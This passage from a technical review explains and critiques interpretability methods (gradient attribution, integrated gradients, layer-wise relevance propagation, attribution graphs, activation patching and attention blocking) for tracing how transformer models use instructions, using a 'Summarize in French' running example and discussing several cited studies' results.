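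Replacing $x_i$ with the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ gives a score for each token at each layer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mapped gradient attributions this way, averaged over 400 concepts injected into a model's hidden states. In the middle and late layers, several of the words that mark whose turn it is in the conversation had high scores. If information from an instruction collects at such words, the scores at the instruction's own positions will fall even though the instruction still affects the output just as strongly.

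Normalisation causes a stranger problem. Leaving aside a learned scale, the last step of a Llama model is

$$z = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h_n^{L}\cdot w}{\lVert h_n^{L}\rVert}, \qquad w = w_{\text{Le}} - w_{\text{The}}$$

Doubling $h_n^{L}$ leaves $z$ unchanged. The gradient is therefore at right angles to $h_n^{L}$, so gradient times input is exactly zero, even though the instruction can affect this choice only through that vector.

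### Saturation and integrated gradients

A zero gradient doesn't mean that an input had no influence. Take a function of one variable that rises and then levels off:

$$f(x) = \min(x, 1)$$

At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. But removing the input by setting $x$ to 0 lowers $f$ from 1 to 0, so the input was responsible for the whole output.

Probabilities level off in the same way. If "Le" and "The" are the only candidates and $z$ is 7, "Le" has a probability of 99.9%, and the slope of that probability with respect to $z$ is 0.0009, compared with 0.25 at $z = 0$. A score based on the gradient of the probability would be smallest where the instruction had worked best, which is a good reason to use logits.

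Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x' + t(x - x')}\,dt$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. In general, the scores of all the tokens add up to the difference in $z$ between the actual input and the baseline. Later impossibility results show that scores can add up correctly without predicting how the model would respond to a different prompt.

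The average is an integral that a program has to estimate from, say, 50 points along the line, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Most of those points are mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any text, so the model may behave oddly there.

The baseline matters as much as the comparison prompt does elsewhere. With zero vectors as the baseline, the scores explain the difference between the prompt and something no user would type. "Summarize in German" is a more meaningful baseline, provided it has the same number of tokens as the original prompt. But if only one token differs, every other token gets a score of exactly zero, and "French" gets the whole difference in $z$. Running both prompts and subtracting their values of $z$ gives the same number with far less computation. Integrated gradients is more useful when several tokens differ, or when one applies it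 to the hidden states at a layer.

### Combining gradients with attention

Several methods take the gradient with respect to an attention weight instead of an embedding. In the notation of the layer update, where $u_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after the attention block,

$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_{ij}} = \big(a_{ij}\,v_j W_O\big)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial u_i}$$

The first factor on the right is the vector that norm-based analysis measures. The second is the direction in which a change at position $i$ would raise $z$, taking all later layers into account. An attention sink with a tiny value vector therefore scores close to zero however much attention it gets, and a vector that pushes towards English gets a negative score.

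Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, used this product to improve attention flow, the measure that treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes. Their best variant, AGF, averages over the heads and sets negative values to zero:

$$\text{capacity}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\text{heads}} \max\Big(a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_{ij}},\; 0\Big)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. Here $z$ is the output of a classifier. A token's score is the amount that reaches it when the total flow through the network is as large as possible.

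The maximum total flow through the network can usually be achieved in several ways, which give the tokens different scores. In tests on sample sentences, two equivalent ways of setting up the network always led to different scores. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the solution unique by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the flow through a connection approaches zero or the connection's full capacity.

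They evaluated the method on five BERT classifiers, four for review sentiment and one for news topics. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted label. A larger drop means the tokens the method scored highest mattered more to the prediction.

| Texts | Rollout | Attention flow | AGF | Best method by other researchers |
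|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film review sentences) | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

Adding gradients clearly improved attention flow on every dataset, but the resulting method beat the best competing method by a large margin only on IMDB. On Amazon and AG News, where integrated gradients came second, the margin was 0.005. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the weaker Yelp result to slang and typos, but they didn't test this explanation.

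They also prove that the scores are Shapley values, which in game theory are a fair division of a group's earnings, based on what each member adds to every possible smaller group. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the proof defines a group's earnings as the sum of its members' flows in a single solution for the full text, so every token trivially adds its own flow to any group. No step of the proof involves what the model would do if a token were removed.

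AGF would need changes before it could be used on "Summarize in French", since the published software handles only encoders. Its network also has no separate edges for the residual connection, which carries most of the hidden state in a large decoder. The capacities leave out negative values, so the score could not show an article pushing the summary towards English.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

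Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of one logit, or the gap between two, and passes it back through the network as "relevance". Arras and colleagues give its central principle, conservation, which means that the relevances in each layer add up to the output being explained:

$$\sum_j R_j^{\ell-1} = \sum_k R_k^{\ell} = z$$

In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If input $x_j$ adds $x_j w_{jk}$ to output $k$,

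$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{m} x_m w_{mk}}\,R_k$$

Programs add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator because contributions that nearly cancel can produce huge scores. Without $\varepsilon$, two inputs that contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 10 receive 30 and −20.

LRP passes relevance unchanged through the nonlinear function in a feed-forward block. Combined with the linear rule, this multiplies every contribution to a neuron by $g(s)/s$, the same factor that Kobayashi and colleagues obtained from integrated gradients. LRP therefore can't predict the effect of removing a token either.

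The usual rule for normalisation treats the hidden state's divisor as a constant, which avoids the zero score at the last layer. With $\lVert h_n^{L}\rVert$ fixed, multiplying the hidden state by the gradient gives exactly $z$, all of which can propagate back to earlier layers.

Attention is harder because it multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half of the relevance to each. The half that belongs to the weights then has to pass through the softmax. If $q_i$ are the scores that enter it and $s_i$ the weights that come out, the rule is

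$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

Suppose two tokens both have an attention score of 2, so each gets half of the attention, and their attention weights have relevances of 1 and 0. The scores then receive relevances of 1 and −1. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the attention weights unchanged, but the scores would receive relevances of 6 and −6. The attribution therefore depends on a constant that has no effect on the model's output. The total relevance also changes at this step, from 1 to 0.

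Older versions of LRP avoided some of these difficulties by propagating relevance through less of the model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers to rank the heads of a translation model, but did not trace relevance back to the words. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations for whole transformers did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks. AttnLRP does, and it gave better rankings than ALTI-Logit on Llama models in Arras and colleagues' subject–verb tests.

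The method also takes little compute for what it covers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form that computes the input times a modified gradient in one backward pass, with small changes to the rules at nonlinear functions, attention and normalisation. Explaining one output token should therefore take about one forward and one backward pass, plus memory for the intermediate results. Scoring each word of a 100-word summary separately takes many such passes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes an implementation that goes through the graph of operations that software already builds for backpropagation, so researchers don't have to rewrite the rules for each new architecture.

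### Gradient studies of instruction words

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used gradient times input to compare responses that followed an instruction with responses that ignored it. The main model was Vicuna, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

For each token of a response, they scored every token of the prompt by its effect on the response token's probability. They divided these scores by the highest one, multiplied by 10, rounded up, and set everything up to 7 to zero. A prompt word therefore counts only if its score is more than 70% of the highest. If $S_n$ is the list of a prompt word's scores over the whole response, its "importance density" is

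$$a_n = \frac{\lVert S_n\rVert_1}{\lVert S_n\rVert_4}$$

where $\lVert S_n\rVert_1$ is the sum of the scores and $\lVert S_n\rVert_4$ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. If a word has the same score for $m$ response tokens and zero for the rest, its density is $m^{3/4}$, which is 1 for a single token and 8 for sixteen. The measure thus rewards words that matter throughout the response. The paper claims that, of two words with equal totals, the one with the higher peak gets the higher density, but this formula does the opposite. Fortunately, that suits the hypothesis better, which was that a model follows an instruction if the instruction's words keep guiding it.

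Wu and colleagues marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and labelled a response as "followed" if it addressed what the user wanted, whether or not it was correct. The table gives the average density of the instruction words. The last column is an estimate that assumes the densities are normally distributed with the reported standard deviations of about 0.5.

| Test set | Followed | Ignored | Implied ROC AUC |
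|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

The density therefore separates the two groups about as well as Influence did for French summaries, and does so on a much wider range of requests. Wu and colleagues add that the position of instructions at the beginning or end of the prompt can't fully explain the difference. Vicuna's responses also had densities 0.17 to 0.29 higher than the original LLaMA's.

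The rescaling gives some prompt word the maximum of 10 for every response token, even if no prompt word had much effect. The density therefore shows whether instruction words mattered more than the rest of the prompt, but not whether they mattered much. Longer responses also give a word more chances to score, so the comparison relies on a further normalisation that Wu and colleagues applied across responses.

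A deeper problem is that the scores explain only the response the model wrote. When LLaMA was asked to analyse the tone of an email, it repeated the email without analysing it. The copied words naturally depend on the email, so the instruction gets a low density, which describes the failure accurately but does not identify its cause. For the English summary, the gradient of $z$ at the first word would come closer to identifying the cause, because it measures whether the instruction favoured the French word that the model didn't write.

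Later studies look for the parts of the network involved. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) follows individual paths through the layers and calculates what each adds to the output logits. There are too many paths to examine them all, but the highest-ranking ones generally started at the token that completed the instruction. In a task with two sentences of instructions, they already started at the full stop after the first sentence. Adding up scores over all instruction words could therefore hide that most of the contribution comes from one punctuation mark.

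In the study, most heads along these paths showed activity distinguishable from noise. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) also concludes that instructions act through a more diffuse set of heads than examples do. In the Llama 3.2 3B models, only 7 of the 20 most important heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. A measure that keeps only the strongest heads may therefore work less well for instructions than for examples.

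*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies heads whose outputs literally describe the task, and finds that how strongly different prompts activate these heads can explain differences in performance. At least some failures occur because representations of other tasks dilute the signal. If a request to continue the English text competes with the request for a French summary, the gradient for "French" could be normal even when the prompt fails.

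### Attribution graphs

Gradients and LRP give each token a score, but they don't show what kind of information it supplied. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which describe the steps between input and output. Their nodes are the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and "features", which are patterns of activity that researchers can often interpret, such as one that appears when the text is about the French language.

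To find the features, the researchers train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Only a few are active at any position. For a particular prompt, the researchers then build a replacement model with these features in place of the feed-forward blocks. They add error terms to correct for the second network's errors, and fix the attention weights and normalising factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.

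With those parts fixed, the input to every feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and each unit of that activation adds $w_{s\to t}$ to the input of feature $t$, summed over all routes through attention and the residual stream, then the direct link from $s$ to $t$ has strength $a_s w_{s\to t}$. This is again gradient times input, applied to a model in which saturation between neighbouring features cannot occur.

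To get from direct links to total influence, the method takes the absolute values and scales them so that the links into each node add up to 1. If the matrix $D$ contains these shares, the sum over routes of every length is

$$B = D + D^2 + D^3 + \cdots = (\mathrm{Id} - D)^{-1} - \mathrm{Id}$$

Rollout similarly sums over routes, but between whole hidden states. A feature graph can show "French" activating an early-layer feature for the French language, which then activates features that favour French words. But because influence is calculated from absolute values, two links that cancel each other both add to it, as they do in Silva and colleagues' score.

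Two scores measure how much of the calculation the error terms are responsible for. Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature receives half of its input from "French" and half from another error term:

- The replacement score is the share of the total influence that comes from the prompt's tokens and passes through features. Here "French" accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the error terms for the remaining 0.6, so the score is 0.4.
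- The completeness score is the share of incoming links that don't come from error terms, weighted by how much the receiving node affects the output. The output node has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67.

The replacement score is stricter, because an early error term on a route disqualifies everything downstream of it. A high score on either measure means the features account for most of the graph. It doesn't prove that the original network uses the same steps, since the second network was trained to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and could do so by another method.

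Because attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, they leave out much of what matters for instructions. Suppose a head usually brings "French" to the final position but in one prompt attends to the article instead. The graph for that prompt has no strong link from "French" and doesn't show why the head attended elsewhere, which may be the whole explanation for the English summary.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, also from 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to attention itself. The score that a head computes for two positions is a product of two vectors, so if each hidden state is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out position encoding and the scaling from normalisation,

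$$q_i\cdot k_j = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \big(f_a W_Q\big)\cdot\big(g_b W_K\big)$$

where $f_a$ are the feature vectors at the position that gathers information, $g_b$ those at the position it attends to, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the head's query and key matrices. A large term might pair a feature for "about to choose a language" with one for "name of a language". This accounts for the score at "French", but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. If the weight is low because the beginning-of-text marker has an even higher score, one has to explain that score too.

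### How depth and length limit sensitivity

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derived an upper limit on how sensitive the final position can be to each input token. They treat the attention weights as independent of the input and replace each normalisation with a constant. As *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) shows, the limit can be written as one entry of a product of matrices:

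$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert \le K\,\big(M^{L}\cdots M^{1}\big)_{ni}, \qquad M^{\ell} = \mathrm{Id} + \tfrac{1}{\beta}A^{\ell}$$

Here $y_n$ is the normalised hidden state from which the model predicts the next token, $A^{\ell}$ is the matrix of attention weights, and $\beta$ and $K$ are constants. If $\beta$ is 1, this product is attention rollout multiplied by $2^{L}$. Under these assumptions, rollout therefore gives an upper bound, up to a constant factor, on sensitivity as measured by gradients. A low bound limits how much effect an instruction can have, but an instruction may have no effect even when the bound is high.

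The upper bound is also extremely high because $K$ contains a factor for each feed-forward block. If each factor were 2, a 32-layer model would have a $K$ of at least 4 billion. The formula is more useful for comparing positions than for predicting a gradient, but even comparisons are risky because the true sensitivities may be far below their bounds.

The comparison favours early tokens. Information from the last token can reach the final position in only one way, by staying there in every layer. In a 32-layer model, a token ten places earlier has more than a billion routes, although most carry very little. Chowdhury calculates the effect for uniform attention without residual connections. With one layer, all positions have equal influence. With $H$ layers, a token at fraction $x$ of the prompt has a relative influence of

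$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

With two layers, a token 1% of the way into the prompt has about 7 times as much influence as one in the middle, and with four layers it has about 290 times as much. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a more general version that includes residual connections. If later positions tend to attend to later tokens, the share of influence from any opening stretch of the prompt never falls from one layer to the next.

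Prompt length matters because each row of attention weights sums to 1. The limits for all the tokens in a prompt therefore add up to a fixed total, and doubling the length of the article halves the average limit per token. An instruction at the very beginning may keep most of its share, but one near the end can lose it. Gradient scores, like Influence, are therefore comparable only between prompts of equal length.

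*Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) objects that treating attention weights as fixed ignores the queries and keys. This is a serious omission for instructions, whose main effect may be to change where heads attend. For example, capitalizing "French" could redirect a head in a later layer, and the formula would not capture this.

Barbero and colleagues did find failures of the expected kind in Gemini 1.5, a large commercial model of the time. They asked it for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, and it began answering "one" once the string reached only about 300 digits. It found a zero at the start much more easily. A hint that the answer wasn't necessarily a 1 helped considerably, so the information about the zero was sometimes still recoverable.

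They also proved that when a prompt ends in a repeated token, adding one more repetition changes the final hidden state less and less as the prompt gets longer, if the effect of position encoding fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached the limit of the model's numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. Once the difference falls below that limit, the model cannot respond differently to the two prompts. Varied digits delayed the effect, and a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states distinct. An ordinary English article is far more varied than a string of ones, so this kind of collapse is unlikely to be why a model ignores "Summarize in French".

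## Interventions: replacing or blocking the instruction inside the network

A gradient estimates how a small change would affect the output, but researchers can also make a large change inside the model while it runs and observe the result. To study instructions, they mostly use activation patching, which replaces hidden states with those from another prompt, and attention blocking, which stops some tokens from receiving information from others.

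### How patching and blocking work

Activation patching needs two prompts that match token for token except in the instruction. For example, "Summarize in French" and "Summarize in German" work if each language name is a single token.

1. Run the model on the German prompt and save its hidden states after every layer.
2. Run it on the French prompt and record the answer.
3. Run the French prompt again, but after layer $\ell$ overwrite the hidden state at "French" with the one saved at "German". The later layers then compute from this mixture.
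4. Check whether the summary is now in German.

Researchers repeat this replacement at every layer and at other positions. If the summary switches to German, replacing that state is enough to change the answer, at least while everything else stays as it was in the French run. If nothing changes, either no later layer uses the information at that position, or copies of "French" elsewhere outweigh it. Mixing the two runs also creates a state that no real prompt would produce, which can distort the result.

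Attention blocking needs only one prompt. It sets the attention scores for chosen links, such as the one from "French" to the final position, to minus infinity in one or more layers, so the softmax gives those links a weight of zero. The causal mask does the same for later tokens. If the model stops writing French, it needed the blocked links. If it still writes French, the links were unnecessary, although the model may normally use them.

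The remaining weights still have to sum to 1, so they grow. If the blocked token $j$ had a weight of $a_j$, the head's new average is

$$\frac{1}{1-a_j}\sum_{k\neq j} a_k v_k$$

Value Zeroing, the method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that works on one layer at a time, sets $v_j$ to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. It gives the same sum as blocking, but without the factor in front. For an instruction word with a weight of 0.02, that factor is 1.02, so the two methods hardly differ. For an attention sink with a weight of 0.8, the factor is 5, so blocking the sink would make the rest of the head's output five times as large. This could disrupt the model even if the sink itself contributed nothing.

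Patching and blocking can also disagree for a good reason. Suppose the model stores the request for French at two positions, and a researcher either inserts one of these states into a prompt without the instruction or blocks one of them in the full prompt:

| How the model uses the two states | Inserting one | Blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Output changes | No change |
| It needs both | No change | Output changes |

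A negative result from one method is therefore weak evidence until someone has tried the other.

### The layer at which the keyword stops mattering

Pola and Balasubramanian used patching to look for the layer at which Llama models begin to carry out an instruction. Their matched prompts cover three tasks. In each, changing a keyword in the instruction changes the correct answer:

- Key–value: the prompt lists two fields, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and asks for the value of one of them.
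- Quote attribution: Jack wants to go to the park and Ben to the river, and the model has to say who wanted to go to a given place.
- Letter selection: the model has to give the first or last letter of a word such as "moonlight".

Two-hop versions chain two of these tasks. One prompt lists "color: indigo" and "animal: camel", and the model must give the first letter of the value that matches the keyword. Changing the keyword from "color" to "animal" changes the answer from "i" to "c".

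They replaced the keyword's hidden states layer by layer and calculated the flip rate, which is the share of the $N$ prompts on which the model gave the answer to the other prompt:

$$F_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_n^{\,\ell} = y_n^{\text{other}}\big]$$

Here $\hat y_n^{\,\ell}$ is the model's answer after a patch at layer $\ell$, and the bracket counts 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. To find what they call the onset layer, they fitted a step to this curve. For each possible break $b$, the fit uses one mean for the layers up to $b$ and another for the layers after it. The onset is the break with the smallest squared error, with at least two layers on each side:

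$$b^{*} = \arg\min_{b}\;\Big[\sum_{\ell\le b}\big(F_\ell-\bar F_{\le b}\big)^2+\sum_{\ell>b}\big(F_\ell-\bar F_{>b}\big)^2\Big]$$

On all three tasks and in all three Llama model sizes, the flip rate was high from the first layers up to the onset and then fell to nearly zero. The onset layer varied between tasks and models, but it was at about the same depth for the two-hop versions as for the simple ones. Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the model has taken in the instruction by this layer, and that the later layers carry it out without reading the keyword again.

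The flip rate must fall at some depth in any model that can do the task. Replacing the keyword before the first layer turns one prompt into the other, so the flip rate there equals the model's accuracy on the other prompt. After the last layer, no attention head remains to read the keyword, so the flip rate must be zero. The step fit also returns an onset however gradually the curve falls. For example, if eight layers had flip rates of 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.2, it would put the onset at the fourth. The result is therefore informative only about how sharply the curve falls and at what depth.

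A simpler explanation for even a sharp fall is that the model has copied the information to other positions. Suppose a head in layer 12 copies "glyph" to the final position, and a head in layer 20 uses the copy to look up "sigma". Replacing the keyword's state after layer 12 then has no effect, so the measured onset is at about layer 12, although the model doesn't start the lookup until layer 20.

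The model may equally well start finding the answer before the onset. In these prompts the content precedes the instruction, so the model can attend to the list from the keyword's position and retrieve "sigma". The patch would then transfer the other prompt's answer instead of its instruction, and the flip rate would look the same. To distinguish these cases, one could take the replacement state from a prompt with different content, say "fruit: plum", and insert it into the prompt with "fruit: orange". An answer of "orange" would mean that the state held the instruction, while "plum" would mean that it already held the answer.

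When Pola and Balasubramanian patched the final position of the 8-billion-parameter model, the flip rate was near zero until the onset and rose shortly after it, which fits the copying explanation. The delay suggests that the information may first pass through the tokens in between ("Final answer only: one word"), which they did not patch. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced such copying in another model of this size. In that model, a phrase switches the output to French, and heads in layers 3 to 7 bring its signal into the last position, long before the final layer turns it into French words.

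The flip rate peaked lower at the final position than at the keyword, probably because of which layers Pola and Balasubramanian patched. After the last layer, the state at the final position alone determines the next token, so replacing it there must produce the other prompt's answer. If they had patched that layer's output, the two peaks should have been equal. They instead interpret the lower peak as a weaker, more compressed influence.

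The two-hop tasks also can't show whether the later layers are executing an instruction or have only just received a copy of it. The keyword matters only for the first hop, so the later layers could do the second hop without it in either case. The evidence supports describing the onset only as the layer where "the model no longer needs the keyword's own hidden state", and only for the first token of a short answer. In a 100-word French summary, every new token can attend to "French" again in every layer.

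### Instruction vectors

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues put the instruction before the content, so the instruction's hidden states cannot contain the answer. A typical prompt tells the model to state whether an animal can fly, then names one. They used OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters in three versions: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version trained further with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

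Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran the full prompt and saved the hidden state at the last instruction token, which was always a punctuation mark. Then they gave the model only the animal, preceded by a filler token, and overwrote the filler's hidden state with the saved one. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the hidden state at a single punctuation mark contains some of the information the model needs to do the task. They call these saved states instruction vectors.

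Their main measure is the reciprocal rank of the correct answer among all tokens, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. The table shows the average increase in the 1-billion-parameter models, with layers numbered from 0:

| Version and task | Best single layer | Best pair of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base, can the animal fly? | 0.05 or less | 0.17 (4 and 8) |
| Base, typical colour of an animal | 0.11 (6) | 0.15 (6 and 13) |
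| Base, antonym of an adjective | 0.14 (1) | 0.16 (1 and 14) |
| Fine-tuned, antonym | 0.14 (3) | 0.14 (3 and 14) |
| Fine-tuned, comparative of an adjective | 0.08 (0) | 0.08 (0 and 15) |

An increase of 0.17 would lift an answer from tenth place to about fourth, so the patch helps but is far from restoring normal performance. On four harder tasks, such as recognising sarcasm and counting objects, no layer or pair raised the reciprocal rank by more than 0.01 in either of the two trained versions of this model. The 7-billion-parameter models showed increases of up to 0.14 on sarcasm, but almost none on the other three tasks.

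### Why single layers can score too low

The flying task shows an effect that Bigoulaeva and colleagues call superadditivity. Two layers together do more than the sum of what each does alone:

$$f(i \cup j) > f(i) + f(j)$$

where $f$ is the improvement from patching the given layers. Layers 4 and 8 together gain 0.17, but separately no more than 0.05 each. A method that tests one layer at a time would find at most 0.10 and leave the remaining 0.07 unexplained.

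The problem is worse when neither layer does much alone. In an invented example, patching layer 4 alone gains 0.02, patching layer 8 alone gains 0.01, and patching both gains 0.17. Both layers would look unimportant in a scan of single layers. But if we patch both and then remove the layer 4 patch, the gain falls from 0.17 to 0.01, so layer 4 now seems to contribute 0.16. By the same calculation, layer 8 seems to contribute 0.15. Averaging each layer's two estimates gives 0.09 for layer 4 and 0.08 for layer 8, which add up to 0.17. This average is the Shapley value, and it takes a lot of computation for many layers because it requires testing every combination of them.

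It is less clear how common superadditivity is. In the fine-tuned model, adding a second layer for antonyms changed nothing. Bigoulaeva and colleagues state the inequality with $\ge$ instead of $>$, so a second layer that adds exactly zero also satisfies it. Their published statistics don't support their claim that the inequality holds to a statistically significant degree for all models and tasks. They scored each of 100 prompts 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't, and ran a t-test on the scores. Tested against a benchmark of one half, such scores cannot produce a finite t statistic above 49 in absolute value, but the published values are all −985 or lower.

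The published values can be reproduced exactly if the test used a benchmark of 50, perhaps because someone entered a percentage instead of a fraction. On that assumption, the published values imply that the inequality held on 57% of the prompts for layers 4 and 8 in the flying task, and on 1% for layers 3 and 4 in the base model's object-counting task. In the counting task, layer 3 alone raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.16, and the best pair raised it by only 8.72.

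The choice of measure can also create superadditivity. Suppose the correct answer starts in 50th place, either patch alone lifts it to 10th, and both together lift it to 2nd. The reciprocal rank rises by 0.08 for each patch and by 0.48 for both, even if their effects on the logit add up. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also saw superadditivity in the logits of the 7-billion-parameter models, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. They prefer ranks because a vector with a very large norm can raise the logits of all tokens at once.

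Another possibility is that the animal's tokens need the instruction at several depths. In an ordinary run, they can attend to the full stop in every layer. With a patch at layer 8 only, they go through the first layers without any instruction. With a patch at layer 4 only, the later layers keep updating the state at the filler's position, but without access to the rest of the instruction. Patching both layers would then help because it is closer to having the instruction in the prompt. Patching every layer at that position would give an upper limit for comparison.

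### Instruction vectors as selectors of later circuits

Because single-layer patches can miss such combinations, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also used the path tracing described among the gradient methods, which leaves the network unchanged. It turns each feed-forward block into a plain matrix that is valid only for the current input. If the nonlinear function is one that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, the block's output is

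$$W_2\,D\,W_1\,u, \qquad D_{kk} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (W_1 u)_k > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the block's input and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are its two matrices. Normalisation becomes a fixed rescaling in the same way. Every layer is then a sum of linear maps, one for each way through it, and the product of the maps along a route gives that route's contribution to the logits.

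With $H$ heads there are $2(H+1)$ ways through each layer, even if each head leads back to only one token. With 16 heads and 16 layers, there are more than $10^{24}$ routes through the network. To reduce the number, the researchers follow each head only to the token it attends to most, or to the top two or three, and keep a route only if it would put the correct answer among the 100 most likely tokens on its own.

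The method treats the routes' contributions as additive, with the attention weights and the matrices $D$ fixed at their values from one run, although Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe it as free of the additive assumptions behind patching. Like the other methods that fix these quantities, it cannot predict what would happen without the instruction. Following the most-attended tokens also favours attention sinks. Full stops are sinks in some models, which may partly explain why many routes start at the instruction's last full stop.

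They then compared which heads lie on these routes for different instructions. The heads were nearly identical across tasks in the earliest layers but diverged in later ones. They conclude that the early layers use the same general mechanism to build the instruction vector for different tasks, and that this vector then determines which circuit solves the task.

The divergence in later layers is hard to interpret because the method's settings change the result there. For the comparative task in the base model, the active heads found by following each head to one token and those found by following it to two had an overlap of 0.91 in layers 0 and 1 (1 means identical sets), but only 0.25 in layers 4 and 5. If the same task gives such different sets of heads under two settings, a difference between two tasks isn't strong evidence that the instruction selected different circuits. A direct test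 would insert the antonym vector into a prompt for comparatives and check whether the heads associated with antonyms become active.

### Blocking routes in multimodal models

The patching studies examine what a hidden state contains. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses blocking to find the routes that information takes in models that process both images and text. Each of its 2,000 prompts contains an image and a text that support different answers, followed by an instruction to rely on one of them. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

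They blocked links between groups of tokens in three neighbouring layers at a time. To measure the effect, they considered only the two competing answers. Let $p$ be the correct answer's share of their combined probability before blocking and $\tilde p$ its share afterwards. If each answer has only one wording (they allow up to ten), the score is

$$I = \mathrm{sign}(\tilde p-p)\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{\tilde p}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tilde p}\right]$$

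A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a score of −0.37. The score does not measure damage that affects both answers equally, so it would stay at zero if blocking made both a hundred times less likely.

Blocking the output tokens from attending directly to the image or text made little difference, but blocking the instruction tokens from attending to them had a strong negative effect. Blocking the output tokens from attending to the instruction tokens in the deeper layers also had a strong negative effect. The models therefore seem to collect evidence from the image and text at the instruction tokens, then pass the result to the output.

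Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the instruction's content matters or only its position near the end of the prompt. They compared the words that name the source to follow with nearby words about format, such as "Answer the question with a single word". Only blocking the links into the words about the source did serious damage, and this held when they swapped the order of the two parts. This is a much better control than one whose result the causal mask guarantees.

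The same pattern appeared when Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote captions alongside a misleading text. The normal model scored 20.0 on METEOR, which measures similarity to captions written by people. Blocking the links from the image to the output in layers 14 to 16 left the score at 20.0, whereas blocking those from the image to the instruction lowered it to 2.3. We can't tell from the score whether the model then described the misleading text or wrote nonsense, since either would score badly. The unchanged 20.0 also doesn't prove that the output never needs to attend directly to the image, because it could do so in the other layers.

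Zhang, Xu and colleagues also converted the instruction tokens' hidden states into candidate answers. In the early layers, these states favoured the correct answer about half the time, as expected by chance. In the deeper layers, they favoured it in over 95% of the cases where the model went on to answer correctly. When the model relied on the wrong source, the states at the instruction tokens already favoured the wrong answer. Attention still pushed towards the source the user had asked for, but not strongly enough. This is more direct evidence of why a model fails to follow an instruction than most attention scores provide, because it locates the point at which the wrong answer becomes favoured.

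A small number of heads produce most of this effect. Setting the outputs of the top 40 heads (about 5% of the total) to zero at the instruction tokens reduced how often the model followed the text by around 60%, while zeroing 40 random heads had little effect. Amplifying the top 30 heads produced the right answer on up to about 60% of the prompts the model had originally failed.

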